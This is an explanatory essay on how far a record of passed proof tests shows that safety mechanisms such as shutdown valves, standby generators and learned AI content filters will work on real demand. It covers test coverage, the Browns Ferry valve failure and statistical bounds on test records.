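# Whether passing periodic tests of a safety mechanism shows that it will work in a real emergency

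## What a safety test is taken to show

A safety mechanism is a device or system that stops a dangerous process, or limits the harm, when something goes wrong. Examples include shutdown valves in gas plants, standby generators in hospitals and emergency brakes in lifts. Most of them stand idle for months or years, so the people who depend on them seldom see them work. Engineers therefore schedule periodic tests, in which someone starts the generator or closes the valve and records a pass or a failure. Operators and regulators treat the record of passes as evidence that the mechanism will work in an emergency. That inference rests on several assumptions about the test, the mechanism and the emergency, any one of which can be false even if the others are true.

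A shutdown valve on a pipeline stays open in normal operation and must close if the pressure climbs too high. If a technician tests one by closing it once a year, it might pass all of its first ten tests. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, considers a component that develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate of two per million hours. With yearly tests, such a component goes through an average of about 56 test intervals before the one in which it first fails. A reasonably good valve would therefore be expected to pass ten tests in a row. Inferring from this record whether the valve will close in a real emergency is harder and requires some definitions.

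### Demands, hidden failures and integrity levels

A demand is a real event in which the mechanism has to act. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a summary of a reliability course at the same university, adds that the action may prevent the undesired event or reduce its consequences. For the valve, a demand is a surge in pressure. Before the valve can respond, a sensor has to register the pressure, and a logic unit has to compare the reading with a limit and send a signal. Engineers call the sensor, logic unit and valve together a safety instrumented system.

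A hidden failure is a fault that stops the mechanism from acting but goes unnoticed until the mechanism is tested or needed. Many dangerous faults in electronics with built-in self-tests are not hidden, because the self-tests soon raise an alarm and staff can then make repairs. But a valve that has seized open looks the same as a working open valve. Rausand and Lundteigen observe in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that most shutdown valves stand open during normal operation, and that automatic diagnostics can reveal almost nothing about them in that position.

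Idle mechanisms need tests because their failures can go unnoticed. When a pump in constant use breaks down, the flow stops and somebody notices, but an idle valve can break down with no visible effect. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the probability that such a failure has occurred keeps rising until someone finds and repairs it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* points out that a failed system of this type becomes hazardous only when it is called on to act, and that a test is useful because it can find the fault first.

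The process industries follow standard 61511 of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its first edition (IEC, 2003) defines a proof test as one that reveals undetected faults so that staff can restore the system to its designed function. The 2016 edition, quoted in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017), calls for repair to an "as new" condition or as near to it as is practical.

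Most plants cannot create a real pressure surge to see whether a valve responds, so they use a simulated test, which imitates the condition that would trigger the mechanism. A technician applies false pressure to the sensor with a calibrator and watches whether the valve closes. Even this can be expensive. In a worked example by Green and Bell, one five-hour test of a single safety function costs about £137,550, of which £136,000 is lost production. Stopping and restarting a plant also carries some risk, so operators have legitimate reasons to test rarely or to test only part of the chain from sensor to valve.

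Engineers summarise the reliability of an idle mechanism as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not act when a demand comes. Vatn warns that the name is slightly misleading, because the calculation gives the probability that the mechanism is in a failed state at a given moment, whether or not a demand arrives then. Averaged over time, this probability equals the fraction of time the mechanism is out of action. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an average PFD of 0.0027, which means about 118 hours out of action in five years.

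That fraction equals the chance of failure in an emergency only if emergencies are equally likely whether or not the mechanism is working. IEC describes a plant where this may not hold, because the ordinary control system and the protection system contain similar equipment. One cause may disable both, and the control system's failure then creates an emergency when the protection system cannot respond. A protection system could be out of action for only a few hours a year and still fail in most emergencies, if most of them happened during those hours.

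For mechanisms that face less than about one demand a year, the standards sort the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) into four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of the PFD, so a mechanism that fails in one demand out of 100 cuts the frequency of accidents by a factor of 100.

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
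|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A valve that has two hidden failures per million hours and is tested yearly has an average PFD of about 0.009, roughly half the product of the failure rate and the test interval. This is just inside level 2. Level 4 is rarely achievable in practice, and IEC tells designers to avoid any single function that needs it where they reasonably can, because that performance is hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant.

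### The assumptions behind a pass

Textbook formulas for the PFD usually assume what engineers call perfect testing. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, this means that the test conditions are identical to those of a demand, that the test reveals every dangerous hidden failure and introduces no new ones, and that repair leaves the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though "in some cases realistic enough". That seems fair for a formula that takes its failure rate from other data, but someone who argues directly from ten passes to confidence in the valve needs to assume more.

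The test has to exercise every part that a real emergency will need. IEC requires proof tests to cover the entire system, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, but many tests cover less. According to Green and Bell, a functional test, in which a technician creates the trigger condition and sees the valve close, does not confirm the exact setting at which the sensor trips, whether the valve shuts tightly, or whether every voting arrangement among duplicate sensors works. Some parts cannot be tested directly. HSE cites the powder canisters that suppress explosions, which a test would destroy. Test coverage is the share of dangerous hidden failures that a given test can find.

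The test conditions also have to match those of a real demand. A valve may close smoothly when the line is idle but stick against full flow. Lundteigen (2007) remarks that there are many "good" reasons (her quotation marks) why a functional test differs from a real demand. Cost and safety are presumably among them. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD*, give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place. Test smoke sets it off every time, but smoke from a real fire may never reach it. Such a fault is a test-independent failure, which only a real demand would reveal.

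The number of tests also matters. Suppose the pipeline valve failed ten times as often as the one above, with 20 hidden failures per million hours. Its average PFD would be about 0.08, which belongs in level 1. It would still pass ten annual tests in a row about one time in six. Ten passes make it less likely that the valve is this bad, but they do not rule it out, and they are far from enough to support a claim of level 3 or 4.

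A pass also shows the valve's condition only at the time of the test. Anyone who relies on it months later is assuming that the valve has stayed sound since. With the original failure rate, the probability of a hidden failure rises from zero just after a perfect test to about 1.7 percent just before the next one. The PFD calculation allows for this by averaging the probability over the interval, but it assumes that this valve fails at the same rate as the valves that supplied the data. The average will be too low if corrosive gas or vibration wears this valve faster.

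The test itself should not change anything that matters. It can do harm, for instance if a technician forgets to reopen an isolation valve afterwards, or make the equipment look better than it is. Rausand and Lundteigen list both extra wear on components and less sticking of seals among the effects of frequently closing a valve part of the way as a check. A related problem is preconditioning, which means working on or operating the equipment just before a test in a way that makes a pass more likely. If staff lubricate the valve on the morning of the test, a pass is evidence that the valve works when freshly lubricated, but it will probably be dry in an emergency.

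The usual arithmetic also assumes that duplicate units fail independently. Suppose two of the original valves are in the same line, either can stop the flow, and both are tested once a year on the same day. If their failures are independent, the pair fails in only about one demand in 10,000, against one in 115 for a single valve. Vatn states that the formula depends on independence, and that in practice bad maintenance, design errors or excessive stress can disable several components at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Separate passes for each valve give little information about this risk, because both valves can work on the day of the test and still share a weakness that appears only in an emergency.

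More frequent testing helps with only some of these assumptions. It adds trials and shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed, but it does not correct for a fire detector in the wrong place or a step that the test procedure leaves out. Frequent tests also create more opportunities to damage the mechanism.

The numbers attached to integrity levels also cover only some kinds of failure. IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and other degradation, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause in the specification, design, installation or software and can be removed only by a modification. Vatn notes that IEC 61508, the general standard behind the process-industry one, quantifies only the random kind. A calculated PFD of 0.009 may therefore be accurate for random failures but leave out a design error that would make the mechanism fail in an emergency.

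### Learned safety filters and benchmarks

Software developers now make a similar inference about mechanisms with no moving parts. A safety filter is a component that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks the unsafe ones. A learned filter is trained on examples to tell safe from unsafe, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. A chatbot's filter, for example, might read each user message and block requests for help with building a bomb. Each such request is a demand, and the filter fails on demand when it lets one through. Because the filter does not wear out, all its failures are systematic. A message that gets through once will generally keep getting through until someone changes the filter.

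The usual evidence for such a filter is its score on a benchmark, a fixed and labelled set of test cases. If a benchmark includes 200 harmful messages and the filter blocks 190 of them, it misses 5 percent. As a PFD, 0.05 would fall within integrity level 1, but the comparison is limited because the bands in the table apply to mechanisms that face less than about one demand a year. For mechanisms in frequent use, the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead. A popular chatbot might receive 1,000 harmful requests a day, and a filter that missed 5 percent of them would let 50 through.

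Two of the assumptions apply to the filter almost unchanged. Suppose that 190 of the 200 harmful test messages are in English and the filter misses five of them, while it misses five of the ten in other languages. The overall miss rate is 5 percent. If real harmful requests are split evenly between English and other languages, and the filter misses the same share of each as before, the miss rate rises to about 26 percent. The increase comes entirely from a change in the demand profile, which is the mix of conditions or inputs that real demands present and how often each occurs. The number of trials is also a problem, because the miss rate for other languages is based on only ten messages and the true figure could easily be 25 or 75 percent.

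The assumption that the mechanism stays sound means something different for a filter than for a valve. The valve ages between tests, so each annual test yields new information. An unchanged filter gives essentially the same answers each time it runs on the same benchmark, so a second run adds almost nothing. But developers update the filter or the chatbot behind it, and users find new ways to phrase old requests. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and those it handles in use. Such a shift can make an old score worthless even if the filter has developed no fault.

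The other three assumptions have rough counterparts. A benchmark may test only the filter, while real protection also needs the surrounding software to pass the filter the whole message and act on its result. Running the benchmark doesn't wear out the filter, but developers who adjust the filter until it does well on those 1,000 messages can raise its score without making it better on others. Two filters trained on similar examples may well miss the same requests, just as two valves from one faulty batch may stick on the same day.

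## Faults the test cannot find, and faults that arise between tests

The pipeline valve's average PFD of about 0.009 depends on how long a fault goes undetected. A fault that the yearly test can find lasts a year at most. A fault that the test cannot find may last until staff strip the valve down or an emergency comes. Over a long service life, such faults can account for most of the PFD even if they are a small minority.

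### Rising risk between tests

Engineers write λ (lambda) for the rate of hidden failures, here 0.000002 per hour, and τ (tau) for the interval between tests, here 8,760 hours. They usually assume that λ is constant, meaning that an old valve is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, warns that this may be a simplification for some types of equipment.

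At t hours after a perfect test, the chance of a hidden failure is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in almost a straight line to λτ, the 1.7 percent mentioned earlier, just before the next test. If the test finds a fault, staff repair the valve, and if it finds none, they know that the valve is sound. Either way the chance drops back to zero and the climb begins again, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of a tooth is half its peak:

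PFD = λτ/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

Considering a single fault gives the same answer. The fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the year between tests, so it stays hidden for six months on average. Multiplying the failure rate by those six months gives the fraction of time the valve is out of action.

Hauge and colleagues note that a system may meet its target on average and still miss it shortly before each test. The valve's average probability of failure, 0.88 percent, is in integrity level 2, but its probability just before a test, 1.7 percent, is in level 1. Testing every six months would halve both figures only if each test found every fault and the extra tests did no harm.

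### Adding test coverage

Suppose that the yearly test finds only 80 percent of the hidden failures. Rausand and Lundteigen treat such a valve as two imaginary components, either of which can disable it. One has only the faults that the test can find, which arise at a rate of Cλ, where C is the test coverage. The other has only the faults that the test misses, which arise at a rate of (1 − C)λ. A missed fault stays in place until a real demand exposes it or until staff renew the whole valve in an overhaul. If T is the time between overhauls, the average PFD is approximately

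PFD = Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

With 20 years between overhauls, T is 175,200 hours. Faults the test can find contribute 0.8 × 0.0088, or 0.007. Faults it misses contribute 0.2 × 0.000002 × 175,200 / 2, or 0.035. The total is 0.042, nearly five times the figure for a perfect test and one integrity level worse.

| Coverage | Test interval | Time to overhaul | Average PFD | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
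| 100% | 1 year | 20 years | 0.0088 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 year | 20 years | 0.017 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 year | 20 years | 0.042 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 months | 20 years | 0.0385 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 year | 10 years | 0.025 | 1 |

A fifth of the faults produce five sixths of the PFD because each lasts ten years on average instead of six months. Testing twice as often barely lowers the PFD, and even daily tests could not bring the average PFD below 0.035. To return to level 2 with yearly tests, the operator would have to overhaul the valve about every 20 months or find a test with more than 99 percent coverage.

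The record of passes does not show that the valve's chance of a hidden failure is growing, because the valve would pass even with a fault that the test cannot find. That chance is about 0.35 percent just after the first yearly pass, 3.4 percent after the tenth, and about 7 percent after the twentieth.

Rausand and Lundteigen model the same rise with three states: working, failed in a way that the test can find, and failed in a way that it cannot. Between tests, the probability of each kind of failure grows. In the calculation, each test resets the probability of a findable failure to zero but leaves that of an unfindable failure unchanged, so the total probability of failure just after a test is a little higher each year. In their example, the valve fails half as often as the pipeline valve, the test has 80 percent coverage, and an overhaul comes every ten years. Even so, the formula gives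 an average PFD of 0.012, against 0.0044 for a perfect test.

In *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on emergency shutdown valves, Kriescher (2025) reports that many operators leave coverage out of their calculations and that the early IEC standards overlooked it. Later editions require it but offer little guidance on how to determine it.

### Moving the valve part of the way

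To avoid stopping production for a full test, operators can do a partial-stroke test, in which they move the valve through 5 to 20 percent of its travel and then return it. This hardly disturbs the flow, so staff can do it more often than a full test, and it can show that a valve has seized. According to Kriescher, it cannot confirm that the valve would close all the way, close within the required time, or seal once closed.

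The formula for a partial-stroke test has the same form as the one for coverage, with the partial test in place of the yearly test and the full test in place of the overhaul. If a partial test every two months finds 60 percent of the pipeline valve's hidden failures and a yearly full test finds all of them, the average PFD falls by half, from 0.0088 to 0.0044. If the full test has only 80 percent coverage, the average PFD falls by only about a tenth, from 0.042 to 0.038, because the faults that neither test finds still build up over the 20 years.

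Rausand and Lundteigen describe two uses for the gain. An operator can keep the yearly full test and have a safer valve, or save money by doing the full test less often while keeping the calculated PFD the same. In the example with a perfect full test, the operator could wait two and a quarter years between full tests and still calculate 0.0088. That saving depends heavily on the partial test finding 60 percent of the faults. If it really finds only 30 percent, the average PFD is 0.014 and the valve drops to level 1. Because each valve fails so rarely, it would take test records from many valves over many years to reveal the mistake.

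How staff limit the movement also matters. Kriescher describes mechanical stops that hold the valve partly open, and a valve with such a stop in place cannot shut down the process if a real demand comes during the test. Staff can instead cut the power to the solenoid valve that triggers the closure and restore it once the main valve moves. This also tests the solenoid valve, but an operator who holds the switch too long may shut down the plant.

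### Where coverage figures come from

Rausand and Lundteigen's method for estimating the coverage of a partial-stroke test starts from the ways a valve can fail. An analyst takes each one's share of the hidden failures from a database such as OREDA, which collects failure records from oil and gas equipment. The analyst then multiplies each share by the estimated probability that the test would reveal that kind of failure, and adds up the results. Estimating this probability means judging whether the fault would show at all during a partial stroke and whether the reported result would reflect the valve's true condition.

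In one illustration, delayed operation makes up 35 percent of the hidden failures and the partial test finds 95 percent of those, so detecting delayed operation adds about 33 percentage points to the test's coverage. The 95 percent figure is open to dispute because a partial stroke times only the first part of the valve's travel. If an analyst credited the test with finding only half of these failures, the coverage would be about 16 points lower.

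Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis is a more detailed method that applies the same reasoning to individual springs, seals and bearings. It needs a failure rate for each part, and experts disagree about those rates. Even for a complete valve assembly, the rates in the databases Kriescher compares range from about 0.2 to 2.5 dangerous failures per million hours. Manufacturers also publish coverage figures, but often for a test that includes a leakage check the plant does not perform.

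Published estimates of test coverage reflect these difficulties. For a timed full closure with the plant offline and no leakage check, Kriescher finds coverage figures from 35 to 90 percent. For the pipeline valve, with yearly tests and 20 years between overhauls, the lowest and highest figures give average PFDs of about 0.12 and 0.025. The higher PFD does not meet even level 1. Part of the spread comes from different assumptions about what the valve has to do. Two of the sources assume that it must seal to a set leakage limit, which a timed closure cannot check. If the valve only needs to throttle a surge, a small leak is not a dangerous failure and the same test has higher coverage.

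Kriescher's remedy is a fuzzy inference system, a program that uses fixed rules to turn verbal grades such as "low" and "very high" into numbers. Its coverage estimates differed from those of the conventional analysis by up to 3 percent for full-stroke tests and up to 22 percent for partial ones. He concludes that plants could double the usual intervals between tests of both kinds. This seems a large step to take on such evidence, because combining opinions more consistently does not supply the missing observations.

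The faults that a test misses do not appear in its results, so counting them takes a more thorough test, a strip-down of the valve or a record of real demands. Records of ordinary plant shutdowns could help, since shutdowns often operate the safety valves. Hauge and colleagues allow this use of shutdown records but urge great care. The records must contain the same information as a proper test, and staff must separately test whatever the shutdown did not activate.

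### The PDS method

Hauge and colleagues' handbook sets out SINTEF's PDS method, which offers another way to allow for faults that a test misses. PDS is a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of computer-based safety systems. SINTEF maintains the method with a forum of oil companies, equipment vendors and consultants, and the Norwegian oil industry's guideline recommends it. The method adds a separate term to the PFD:

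CSU = PFD + P_TIF

Critical safety unavailability (CSU) is the probability that the mechanism fails to act in an emergency when nobody knows that it is out of action. It is the sum of the PFD, which here covers only hidden failures that tests can find, and P_TIF, the probability that the mechanism fails because of a test-independent failure. A fuller version adds the time when staff know the mechanism is down for repair or testing. The handbook treats this known downtime separately because operators can take extra precautions during it.

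The handbook gives examples of test-independent failures. A technician may test a gas detector by feeding gas into it through a special port, but this will not reveal a blockage in the main openings. A valve may close in every test but lack the force to close against high process pressure. An update to the control software may introduce an error in a sequence that nobody tests.

Most of these are systematic failures, which IEC 61508 leaves out of the calculation. Hauge and colleagues include them because they want the predicted risk reduction to match the reduction achieved in practice. They complain that manufacturers' predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of those seen in operation. They suggest this is partly because manufacturers exclude failures they can attribute to how customers use the equipment.

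In *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method*, Lundteigen (2016) gives 0.0005 as the usual P_TIF for a single component and calls the measure pragmatic rather than theoretically founded. The handbook also has a procedure for adapting the value to a particular application, but routine tests, by definition, cannot supply the data.

For the pipeline valve, the usual P_TIF of 0.0005 raises the total from 0.0088 to 0.0093, which is still within level 2. Assuming 80 percent coverage instead added 0.033, nearly 70 times as much. Over 20 years, the usual P_TIF has the same effect as assuming that the yearly test finds 99.7 percent of all hidden failures. An engineer who chooses between the two methods out of habit could therefore change the valve's rating by a whole integrity level.

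Lundteigen and Rausand say in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* that there is no general rule for choosing between a constant and the coverage formula. They recommend asking whether regular testing has any effect on the fault. A fire detector installed in the wrong place is equally badly placed throughout its life, so a constant suits that fault. Wear in a part that the test does not reach becomes more likely with age, so the coverage formula represents it better. An overhaul would remove the wear, but installing a new detector in the same place would not correct the bad placement.

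Even a small P_TIF can rule out a claim of very high reliability. A component with a P_TIF of 0.0005 cannot reach level 4, however often staff test it. If the sensor, the logic unit and the valve each have this value, together they exceed the limit for level 3, even without counting ordinary failures.

### The injection valve at Browns Ferry

On 23 October 2010, during a refuelling shutdown of Unit 1 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, operators tried to start one of the two loops that remove leftover heat from the reactor. According to *Licensee Event Report 259/2010-003-02* (2012) from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the plant, control room lights showed a valve in the loop as open and the pump was running, but no water flowed. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and used the other loop.

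The valve is also on the path that emergency cooling water takes to the reactor after an accident. Inside it, a motor moves a stem that raises and lowers a heavy disc, which blocks the pipe when it sits on its seat. A threaded skirt holds the disc to the stem. The stem can push the disc down directly, but it can lift the disc only through the skirt. Investigators found that the skirt had pulled out of the disc, so the motor could still move the stem up and down while the disc stayed wedged in its seat.

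TVA traced the failure to undersized threads on the skirt, a manufacturing defect dating from the plant's construction in 1968–69. It concluded that pressure trapped between two valves during a routine test had held the disc down while the motor pulled on the stem, until the threads gave way. A test may therefore have caused the failure, which later tests did not detect.

Staff carried out those tests every quarter by operating the valve and timing its travel. *Submittal of Reference Documents Related to EA-11-018 for Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (Guthrie, 2011) contains TVA's answers to the regulator, which include the results. From October 2006 to August 2010, every stroke took between 33.1 and 33.9 seconds. Every two years, staff also compared the position lights with the movement of the stem. All these checks concerned the motor and the stem. The times from before and after the disc separated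 from the stem differ by less than a second, so the stem evidently took about as long to travel without the disc as with it.

TVA could not say exactly when the disc came off, but believed it was before November 2008. The loop still carried water normally on 13 March 2009, probably because the loose disc was free to lift with the flow and became wedged only on a later closure.

TVA did have a test that could reveal a blocked valve. Once in each operating cycle, staff checked a neighbouring valve by pumping at least 9,000 gallons (34,000 litres) a minute through the same line. They had planned this test for the October 2010 shutdown but could not carry it out because no water flowed. In terms of the coverage formula, the wedged disc was a fault that the quarterly test could not find, even if staff had timed the stroke every week. How long the fault stayed hidden depended on how often water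 went through the line, and the gap after March 2009 was 19 months.

TVA's own files also contained evidence of the fault. On 31 October 2008, staff had recorded the motor's electrical current during a stroke. *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), a letter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes this recording as evidence that the disc had come off. A motor normally has to pull harder to lift a disc off its seat, and TVA later used the absence of that extra force to date the separation. But in 2008 its procedure had no criteria for judging such a recording, and the test missed the fault because nobody interpreted the data properly. The NRC thought that a more thorough review would probably have led TVA to find the fault sooner.

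The NRC sent TVA its *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* on 9 May 2011. Red is the regulator's most severe rating, and the Times Free Press reported that there had been only five red findings in the United States in a decade. TVA's event report helps explain the severity. In most accidents, the second loop or other systems could have supplied water, but the plant's procedures for certain fires assumed the loss of the second loop and relied on the one with the broken valve. TVA left these fires out of its first risk analysis and rated the failure's significance as low to moderate.

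The two sides also disagreed about what the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' testing code required. Under the code, staff had to observe such valves every two years and, where practicable, "should" supplement this with flowmeters or other instruments. TVA cited an official interpretation from 1998 that the supplement was not compulsory. On TVA's reading, a plant could comply with this rule for years without confirming that the disc moved with the stem.

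TVA appealed in June and denied that its test programme was inadequate. In August, after an independent review, the NRC upheld the red finding but left the question about the code open, because its own staff and outside experts disagreed. It based the finding instead on TVA's broader failure to make sure the valve could still do its job. One reason it gave was that TVA had left the valve out of a special test programme for motor-operated valves. TVA had reasoned that the valve normally stood open and did not need to move in an emergency. The NRC answered that operators have to close it for some kinds of cooling after an accident.

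TVA also maintained that the loop would have worked in a fire. It concluded from tests and analyses that water pressure and vibration would have freed the disc within seven minutes, which was soon enough. The NRC disagreed, according to the Times Free Press. The events of October 2010 do not settle the matter, because the operators stopped the pump after less than two minutes. Workers later needed hydraulic jacks and heat to remove the disc, which suggests that it was firmly stuck. But TVA pointed out that staff had operated the motor at least four more times before they opened the valve, and that the stem had driven the disc further into its seat. Even if TVA was right about the seven minutes, the quarterly passes were no evidence for its claim, because the tests did not show whether flow could free a wedged disc.

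The case also casts doubt on the assumption that an overhaul removes every fault. TVA fitted a new disc in 1983 but kept the old skirt and did not measure its threads. It refurbished the valve in 2006 without finding the defect. The spare skirt in its stores also had undersized threads, so a new part might have failed in the same way. For a defect of this kind, the T in the formula can be as long as the life of the plant. After the failure, TVA inspected the five similar valves at Browns Ferry, found them intact, and reinforced them with welded supports.

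More elaborate tests may not be enough either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant* describes an injection valve of another design at a plant in Illinois. Workers ran the recommended diagnostic tests on it in 2015 and found no problem, but in 2017 the operator reported that the valve's stem had separated from its discs. The damage may have developed after 2015, so the tests did not necessarily miss anything. However, when workers dismantled 26 valves of the suspect design, they found problems in 24.

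### Weekly generator runs

Many sites start their standby generator every week, far more often than most plants test a shutdown valve, but Dowell's analysis of standby generators still puts their probability of failure on demand (PFD) at 0.1 to 0.3. If the weekly run found every fault, about one run in five would fail at a PFD of 0.1, and more than half would fail at 0.3. A hospital would soon replace a generator that failed that often. If most weekly runs succeed and Dowell's range is right, most of the PFD must come from faults that the weekly run does not reveal.

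In a typical weekly run, a person or a timer starts the generator's engine, which idles for a while without supplying the building. This shows that the battery can turn the engine and that the engine will start. It does not test the sensor that detects a power cut, the switch that connects the building to the generator, or the generator's ability to carry the building's full load. The cooling system may cope with ten minutes of idling but fail after two hours at full power, and a run that burns a few litres of fuel does little to test the rest of the fuel in the tank.

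Faults of this kind remain until someone runs a longer test under load or the mains supply fails. If the site does a full test once a year, such a fault stays hidden for six months on average. One such fault every five years then gives a PFD of 0.1, even if the generator passes every weekly run.

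## How many passes are needed to support a given claim

A fairly unreliable mechanism can pass many tests in a row by luck, so the number of passes limits how strong a claim they can support. This is true even of a generator test that exercises every part, finds every fault and matches a real power cut.

### The bound from a record with no failures

Let p be the probability that a mechanism fails a test. Suppose that p is the same every time and that the outcome of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1, for example, ten passes in a row would happen 35 percent of the time. The usual convention is to rule out only those values of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

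p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Passing a yearly test ten times supports only the claim that a valve fails at most 26 percent of the time. Passing monthly tests for ten years, 120 in all, lowers that limit to about 2.5 percent, which is still in integrity level 1.

| Claim: fails at most once in | Integrity level with this upper limit | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence | Years of monthly tests for 95% |
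|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 29 | 44 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 299 | 459 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2,500 |

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that "95 percent confidence" here means that a mechanism worse than the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing all the tests. This describes how the testing procedure performs and does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this particular mechanism is better than the limit.

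A mechanism also has to be much more reliable than the claim to have a good chance of passing every test. One that fails once in 1,000 demands on average has only a 5 percent chance of passing all 2,995 tests, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance. If the mechanism fails one test, the number of tests needed to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700.

For a valve that develops faults while it stands idle, the years of service matter as well as the number of tests. Ten years without a failure limit the rate of hidden failures to 3/87,600 per hour, or about 34 per million hours, whether staff tested the valve weekly or monthly. The pipeline valve's assumed rate was two per million hours, so ten years of passes could not rule out a valve that fails 17 times as often. With monthly tests, a rate of 34 per million hours gives an average PFD of about 1.2 percent,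 half the 2.5 percent above, which applies just before each test. Weekly tests would cut the average to about 0.3 percent because staff would find faults sooner, but ten years of passes would still give the same limit on the failure rate.

### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a mechanism before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a probability distribution for the mechanism's probability of failure on demand (PFD). This distribution is called the prior, and updating it with the test results gives the posterior.

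A common choice of prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). It is convenient because each failure adds one to a and each pass adds one to b, so after n passes and no failures the distribution is Beta(a, b + n). If a is 1, there is then a 95 percent probability that the PFD is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(b+n)).

The Beta(1, 1) prior treats every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 120 passes, it gives an upper bound of 2.4 percent, almost the same as the bound without a prior. Other priors give very different bounds from the same tests.

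| Prior | Mean PFD before testing | 95% limit before testing | 95% limit after 120 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 95% | 2.4% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.27% |

An engineer who starts with a Beta(1, 999) prior ends with a limit one-ninth that of an engineer who starts with Beta(1, 1). Almost all of that difference comes from the prior, since the tests lowered the first engineer's limit only from 0.30 to 0.27 percent.

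Two engineers can agree on the mean probability of failure on demand (PFD) and still need very different amounts of testing. Salako and Zhao use three priors with a mean PFD of 1 in 10,000: Beta(2, 20000), Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 1000). Before any tests, the probability that the PFD is no worse than 1 in 10,000 is 60, 63 and 83 percent under these priors. Raising it to 99 percent takes roughly 46,000, 36,000 and 15,000 passes respectively. Few people could say which of these priors describes their own opinion, yet the choice can triple the number of passes needed.

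### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who cannot justify a whole curve may still justify one or two points on it. For instance, if the developers had to meet integrity level 3, an assessor might be 90 percent confident that the PFD is no worse than 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with such a statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Salako and Zhao credit the method to a 2011 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright.

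Suppose that the assessor makes only this statement, and that the mechanism then passes 120 tests. How confident can the assessor be that the PFD is no worse than 0.01? The worst prior places the 90 percent at exactly 0.001, the highest value that the statement allows. It places the other 10 percent just above 0.01, because among the unacceptable mechanisms these are the most likely to pass 120 tests. The posterior confidence is then

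0.9 × 0.999^120 / (0.9 × 0.999^120 + 0.1 × 0.99^120) ≈ 0.96

So the passes raise the assessor's minimum confidence in the claim of 0.01 from 90 to 96 percent, but they don't raise it for the claim of 0.001. For that claim, the worst prior puts 90 percent of the probability at 0.001 and 10 percent immediately above it. Mechanisms at these two values pass tests at practically the same rate, so the minimum confidence stays at 90 percent after any number of passes.

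Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many more passes this caution requires. Their target is a 99 percent chance that a program handles its next 46 demands correctly. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, that takes 4,602 passes. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the probability of failure on demand (PFD): below one in a million, between one in a million and a second limit, and above that limit. The worst prior that fits these probabilities requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 passes, depending on the second limit.

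The difference arises because Beta(1, 1) spreads its probability evenly, which puts almost all of it on PFDs that a few thousand passes would rule out. When the second limit is 1 in 10,000, the worst prior puts the same probability at about 1 in 4,200, which thousands of passes would not rule out. An assessor who uses Beta(1, 1) because it looks neutral is relying on that even spread, which may have no evidence behind it.

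For a simple program, the evidence may instead support a probability that the software has no faults at all, and therefore a PFD of exactly zero. Salako and Muhammad discuss an analysis by Strigini and Povyakalo in which the assessor states only this probability. If it is 50 percent, the chance of failure on the next demand after n passes is at most about 0.28/n, or 1 in 3,600 after 1,000 passes. But a single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. Since the assessor said nothing about how often faulty software might fail, the worst case is then that it fails on nearly every demand.

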